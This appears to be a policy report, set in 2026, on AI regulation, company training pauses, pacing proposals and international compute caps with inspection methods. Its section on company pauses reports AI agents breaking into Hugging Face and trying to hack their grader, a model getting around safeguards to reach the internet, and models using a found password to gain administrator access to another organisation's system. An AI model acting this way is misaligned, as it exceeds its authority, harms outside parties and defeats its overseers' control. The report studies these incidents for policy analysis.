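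An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely before training a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 813, introduced the next year, instead proposed an incentive for developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits if state-approved private bodies certified their models as safe.

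New York weakened its law in a similar way. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The final version drops the ban and largely follows SB 53, but it requires incidents to be reported faster, within 72 hours.

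### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU, mostly because of older laws:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Launch postponed from mid-2024 to March 2025 | Data protection |
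| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived about five months after its American launch in October 2024 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | Licence excluded EU residents and companies | Data protection, according to Meta |

In each case the developer had already built the product and offered it elsewhere. Lost sales leave less money for training, but a delay of several months in one market is a small loss for companies of this size. Companies may also exaggerate how much a law they dislike contributed to the delay.

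Data protection law has delayed Meta's use of some training data. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta did not start until May 2025. It kept training models on other data in the meantime.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and a form for people who didn't want OpenAI to train on their data.

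The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days to remove the effect of Europe-wide factors, such as the approach of Easter. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

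To see why it recovered, they estimated how Italians would have behaved without the ban, using a weighted mix of countries whose earlier figures closely matched Italy's. Italian searches for ways around internet blocks rose well above that estimate, as did the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Programmers apparently lost a couple of days finding workarounds and then went back to ChatGPT.

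The drop of half is less certain than the workarounds. In a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, the same economists found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both results come from early 2023, when programmers consulted ChatGPT but wrote the code themselves, so they are weak evidence about the effects of losing today's coding agents.

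The ban led OpenAI to change its privacy practices within a month. There is no sign that the ban slowed the company's research, which took place in California.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

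Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will also assess the monitoring, and a board committee will oversee the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies choose their own auditors because the accord sets up no common auditor or standard testing method.

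Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but promises this general would be hard to test. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Even as law, the four steps would not limit the pace of training or require a company to stop, though they might lead it to discover a reason to do so.

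### Whether federal law should override state law

Technology companies want one national rulebook, and many want it to replace state laws (preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The FTC followed in July 2026 by proposing a policy statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replies that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law.

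The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Three days later the country's governors asked Congress to preserve states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

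The companies' economic argument is mostly about how quickly people adopt AI. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Complying with many different rules is a burden, especially for small companies.

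Overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act would hardly speed up training, because neither law slows it. Preemption matters more for laws states have not yet passed. A state ban on very large training runs seems to fall outside the FRONTIER Act's three areas, though a court might disagree. A broader federal law could block such a ban. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to the three-year version because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At METR's November rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

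### The Sanders–Casar bill to outlaw superintelligence

Two other bills are before Congress. One, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards (U.S. Senate (2026)). Companies could still train models in the data centres they have. The other, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate the most capable models. According to the copy on congress.wiki, it would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying, but it would not stop the developer from training one.

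The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The halt would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

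Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later version, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

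Even the later definition would apply well before AI became far more capable than any person. It is closer to what most people mean by advanced AI, but it doesn't specify whether a system must outperform an average person or an expert. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, helping to design biological weapons or modifying their own functions. A strict regulator might decide that the ban covers some existing models.

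The new department would review a company's plans before development and approve each system before public release. It would also watch for dangerous abilities and supervise their removal. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Officials could check the pause's compute limit before a training run begins, but better training methods would gradually weaken it. On the estimates given earlier, a developer could match GPT-5 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP within about six months to two years. The permanent ban depends on a model's abilities, so better methods would not weaken it, but officials would have to predict those abilities before anyone trained the model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that regulators can reliably judge a model's future dangers, according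 to Common Dreams.

The Sanders–Casar bill's pause also has no end date. The 2025 pause on gain-of-function research had none either, and it overran by almost 11 months as a result. An administration that opposed the bill could prolong the pause by leaving the department half staffed, or undermine it by not enforcing the law.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, Republicans controlled Congress, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers in November, but unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump, who told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", would probably veto it.

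Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, normally 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them voted for the bill, it would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Support is also uneven among people who want stricter rules. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would slow AI without stopping it.

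### Whether the laws were too weak or too late

Legislators did not design these laws to slow AI research, so it would be unfair to count them as failed attempts to do so. The EU deliberately exempted research from its AI Act and lists support for innovation among the Act's aims. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are about disclosure, and a disclosure law can achieve its purpose without delaying any model.

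Some legislators wanted stricter laws. California's SB 1047 would have put conditions on training, but the governor vetoed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned some releases, but the governor weakened it. The laws now in force therefore show how little politicians were willing to impose on the industry up to 2026 and are poor evidence about what a stricter law would achieve.

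The other common explanation is that lawmaking is too slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators later added such rules, but the Commission could not enforce them until more than five years after the proposal.

California was much quicker, with SB 53 taking effect about a year after it was introduced, though it required less. Italy's regulator acted even faster, 11 days after a data leak at OpenAI, because it could use a privacy law that had applied since 2018. Legislatures may be too slow to respond to each new model, but they can give regulators standing powers to act within days. The European Commission now has such a power over the release of models in Europe, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create one over training in the United States.

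## Company pauses in 2026 and the proposals for a legal speed limit

OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed some of their most advanced work in 2026, although no law required them to. The training halts whose length they have disclosed each lasted a few weeks. Both companies now want common limits on AI progress, partly because each expects to lose ground if it slows down alone.

### What the companies stopped

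| Company | What it held back | When, and for how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its model Mythos | February to June | The model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Safety work after the same attack |
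| Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Its models had entered outside computer systems |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | From September, length not given | An agent had reached the internet without permission |
| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | The model did not reliably stay within its authority |
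| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date it restarted the largest run.

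OpenAI's September pause was broader. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. The pause can't have stopped all of OpenAI's work for long, because the company's median researcher used 62% more coding-agent labour, by value, in October than in September. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

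Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge dataset. If the company isn't satisfied with its security by January, it will wait longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time. At METR's November rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks, so the delay will probably hold back progress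 by less than that.

### Which pauses outsiders can check

Outsiders can see that a company has not released a model, but nobody outside Anthropic will see its training run begin. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the run's original start date either.

The best supporting evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it listed its shares. In it, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its parameters from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be accurate.

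Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. The length and timing fit, so it probably is. But the prospectus doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. A company that was short of chips or still preparing its data could postpone a run without losing anything and call the delay a safety measure.

The prospectus also helps explain Anthropic's summer pause. During tests with a partner, four models accessed real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system.

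OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares until 2027, so outsiders have no prospectus to compare with its statements. The company likewise has trouble judging its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's first plan

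In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the development of frontier AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues assess the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but less evidence about how much this automation will speed up AI development or how dangerous it will be.

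If pacing became necessary, they would first define the level at which automated research is likely to be dangerous. Past that level, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure pacing would do more good than harm, because a government might write the rules badly.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the same phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

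1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. For the United States this mainly means talks with China, while keeping its export controls.

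Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Zvi calls this an excellent commitment but says neither company has given evaluators an employee's full access, because both want to protect their intellectual property. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic ended on 29 October, before the postponed training run was due to start, so METR can't confirm the delay in its November report.

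### The five principles for a federal law

The second essay turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles, which UA.News and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) describe in more detail:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the dangers before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
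- **Testing and auditing:** a government agency or a licensed body tests each model, and the government can block one that is too dangerous.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company has to accept them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement:** a company waits before it uses a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- **Pacing:** a company meets set safety standards before its models pass the next level of capability.

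The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement without human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

In the meantime, after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which projects count. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei names nobody to check that Anthropic waits. An embedded evaluator could do this with a log of every job that used the new model, but would still have to judge work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as a better way to find errors in code.

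A law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". With a high threshold, a company could make a series of small improvements and never have to wait, while with a low one, minor updates would trigger the full 90 days.

### How much time the waits would add

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculated the longest delay that Anthropic's promise could produce. He assumed that after recursive self-improvement takes off, there will be six more generations of models before people can no longer stop it, a number he considers generous. He also assumed that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation. The total delay would then be 84 days.

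On the same assumptions, the legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's 14 days would add less than three months.

A company would keep working while it waited. The previous model could still write code and run experiments, researchers could plan the next model, and new chips would keep arriving. When the wait ended, the company would have a queue of work ready for the new model.

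METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80% of its 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without it, Anthropic's pace would be 1.18 times that of October 2025, or 62% of its current pace, and each day of waiting would delay progress by roughly 0.38 days.

| Wait for each model | Six waits with no progress | Six waits at 62% of the normal pace |
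|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 32 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | About 136 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | About 205 days |

The legal wait would then add four and a half to seven months. Even this estimate is probably too high for today's models, because a company would lose only its newest model during the wait, not everything it had gained from AI since October 2025.

The wait would matter more if AI took over most of the research. If a new generation takes 180 days to develop and nothing happens during a 90-day wait, the cycle becomes 50% longer. If AI could build its successor in ten days, the same wait would make the cycle ten times as long. A waiting period does little to slow progress at its current pace, but it could prevent a sudden acceleration, provided that older models can't do most of the same work.

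### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

OpenAI published its statement a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The company proposes limits on how far even a perfectly aligned superintelligence may exceed human capabilities, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

OpenAI also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each new level of capability. At the first level, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models do. The company writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future.

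OpenAI would define the levels using perplexity and other tests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a common ceiling eight days earlier. On OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, GPT-4 scores about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and the company expects further major abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.7.

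If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the later model. A ceiling would therefore depend on small differences, and companies measure this uncertainty on different text. OpenAI takes its test text from its private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement.

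The statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it, so it doesn't yet commit anyone to stop. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the two companies differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI wants shared standards among laboratories, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's limits could restrain AI for longer than a 90-day wait, because each limit would hold until developers met its conditions.

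### Why no company wants to slow down first

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or keep going. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, including its profits and its share of the danger.

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 6 for each | 2 for the company, 8 for the rival |
| Company keeps going | 8 for the company, 2 for the rival | 5 for each |

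If the rival slows down, the company gets a payoff of 8 by continuing and 6 by slowing down. If the rival continues, the company gets 5 by continuing and 2 by slowing down. Each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both get 5 when both could have had 6. A law that reliably cut any company's payoff for continuing by 4 would lead both to slow down. Continuing would then bring 4 if the rival slowed down and 1 if it continued, which is less than slowing down would bring in either case.

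Market pressure is strong. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. It warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions.

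Anthropic's prospectus makes it doubtful that the company would slow down much by itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes that the company will accept evaluators but wants everyone to slow down together or not at all. He reads its central business plan as recursive self-improvement, which a waiting period would restrain.

Still, the choice is less stark than it looks in the table. Both companies did stop some work unilaterally, and an accident could hurt them more than a few weeks' delay. Amodei has written that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos for four months, yet the company remained near the front. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

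Some people want the companies to stop without waiting for rivals, a position known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström supports it because he thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it. In the table, a company that stopped alone would accept a result of 2 in the hope that its sacrifice convinced governments to change the payoffs for everyone. Success would depend on how governments reacted, and a rival might take the company's customers.

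### What antitrust law allows

Companies can't easily solve this problem with a private agreement. America's Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to deny them better products. Plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

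A good purpose doesn't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Earlier, in 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control technology, and they settled without admitting guilt.

Antitrust law allows each company to announce its own pause, and it allows companies to jointly ask Congress for a law. Companies can often agree on safety standards too, if the standards leave them free to compete. An agreement on how fast models may improve is legally riskier, because the companies compete by selling better models.

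Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on everyone, companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other. OpenAI's shared standards would be more exposed to lawsuits unless Congress exempted them or a regulator adopted them as its own rules.

### Objections to the proposals

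Critics who want AI development to stop think the proposals do far too little. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Representative Casar, whose bill with Senator Sanders would ban superintelligence, responded to the second essay by saying that slowing down isn't enough. Zvi supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to satisfy the wording of its risk assessments while ignoring their purpose.

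Amodei describes the 14 days as a first small step and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

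The rules might burden smaller companies more. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share sale, can easily afford evaluators and government tests, while a company trying to catch up would pay the same with much less money. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most start-ups but not the few that might soon challenge the leaders. The waiting period could instead burden the leaders more, because a leader with a much better model would have to wait while a follower could go on using a weaker one.

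Others see the essays as publicity. The first appeared 10 days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and the second 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. When Anthropic called for a pause in June, Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the call as a business strategy, and one person it quoted said that Elon Musk would never slow down. Timing is weak evidence of motive, since almost anything published by a company that releases models every few weeks will appear close to a launch.

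A leaked draft bill is more damaging. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic was promoting it in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Legislators have reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports rather than by its essays, though it may have changed its mind after criticism.

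The objection about China depends on how long the delay lasts. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. If six waits delayed American companies by 12 to 18 months and Chinese companies kept their pace, China would take the lead. If American companies kept working during the waits, the delay would be up to seven months, which would use up most or all of their lead. But Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so they would probably slow down too. Amodei would also tighten export controls to protect the lead, and Zvi agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

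### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

President Trump hasn't adopted the idea of a speed limit. In late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and the White House Accord that he and six companies signed that month sets no speed limit. Amodei's waiting period had no bill text or sponsor in Congress when he proposed it.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which Amodei welcomed. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement quoted by The Express Tribune calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped system or an attack by AI agents, but it doesn't commit either government to slowing its own companies.

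## An international cap on training compute

Amodei's waiting period would still let each new model be bigger than the last. A cap would limit the compute used to train any one model, and would have to cover every country able to build one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two fuller proposals from 2025 set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

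### The limits in the two proposals

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any model had used when he wrote. He would also limit a system's running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by MIRI researchers, is much stricter about training and has no speed limit.

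| | Aguirre | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Counts towards the same cap | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Duty to report training above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, with approval needed |
| Limit on running a model | 10²⁰ operations a second | None, but inspectors monitor the chips |
| Limits on research | No general limits | Ban on better general-purpose methods and AI chips |

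MIRI's limit is lower than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, and about one sixty-sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so MIRI's researchers chose a level that looked safe with 2025 methods and left a margin in case those methods improved. People could keep using larger models that already exist. Amodei would rather base limits on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training the model.

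The two proposals also count compute differently. Aguirre includes the compute used to prepare training data, and if a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, he adds the larger model's training compute to the small model's total. MIRI counts only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters. Under MIRI's rule, a company could use enormous amounts of compute to have an existing model solve problems, then train a new model on the solutions without exceeding the limit. Inspectors might notice, because they would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP.

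### Who has to sign, and what happens to violators

MIRI's researchers estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership, with those two countries in charge and each holding a veto. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members could not sell AI chips to outsiders. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

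Under Aguirre's proposal, the US government would first ask companies to stop any training above the cap and press other countries to do the same, warning that it might lift the pause if those countries refused. The United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the IAEA, which could lower the cap as methods improved.

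Aguirre would enforce the cap mainly through the chips. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote supervisor and would stop working if the permission ran out. MIRI's draft begins with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would let members hack a project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre, even in a country that had never signed. But as in Iran, the threat of strikes could undermine inspection by giving governments a reason to hide sites.

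MIRI's researchers acknowledge that no government is currently willing to sign such an agreement, and that it would end the United States' lead in AI. They suggest starting with measures that build trust, such as sharing information, and adding the limits later.

### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two main tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

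The first step is a register of AI chips. MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. The country lists the type, location and serial number of each chip and updates the list every 90 days. Broken chips stay on the list until inspectors have watched them being destroyed. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because so few companies make them. But the register contains only the chips that owners declare, so it would miss many chips that have already been smuggled.

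At each declared site, inspectors then compare the work the chips could have done with the work the owner reports. For example, 10,000 H100s that are busy 40% of the time can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If the reported jobs add up to 90% of that, the missing 10% is 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a training run at MIRI's limit. At a site ten times as large, a 1% error could hide the same run. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants.

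Inspectors can check the reported jobs by repeating a sample of them on computers they trust and comparing the results. They can also measure the chips' electricity use and intercept the data passing between chips. These methods need more research. For instance, an owner might design code and data to pass the sample test, and an AI program does not always produce exactly the same output twice.

Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training but still let people run existing models. This would solve less of the problem now, because running models appears to speed up AI development. In 2025, MIRI's researchers wrote that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance AI. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused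 most of the company's recent acceleration. Inspectors would now need to know what AI agents were working on, which is much harder than finding out whether somebody was training a model.

Chips could do some of the monitoring themselves. Each one can hold a secret key that lets it sign messages, and inspectors can work out roughly where it is from how quickly it replies. If a signed reply comes back within a thousandth of a second, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to run only for as long as a licence allows.

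Aguirre thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version of this. MIRI's researchers are more doubtful, because owners could refuse to install the software or exploit weaknesses in it. They expect secure versions to take another two to five years, and would keep inspectors in the data centres until then. They are probably right to be cautious, since a state trying to cheat would have far more skill and money than someone unlocking a stolen phone.

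The search for undeclared chips relies on satellite images, electricity records and intelligence work. MIRI's researchers think agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s need roughly 14 megawatts of electricity, while 100 need only about 140 kilowatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary commercial building.

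The other way to find a secret project is through people. MIRI's draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. Inspectors would also interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work, which is more practical than it sounds because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 of them. But the Soviet Union's germ weapons programme employed far more people and still hid its scale for well over a decade, so a small team that believed in its work could keep a secret for longer.

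If evidence did emerge, a country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours of an order from the agreement's council. But the council's decisions must be unanimous, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, where the other would most want to look. A refusal would be a warning sign, but the other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

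Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect determined cheats to get around the monitoring devices until there is much more research. Informants, interviews and spying are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work. An agreement signed in 2027 would depend mostly on these methods and on inspectors inside data centres.

### How long a cap would delay advanced AI

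Suppose advanced AI needs *K* times the effective compute of today's best model, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. This reaches *K*, and advanced AI arrives, after ln *K* / ln *g* years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

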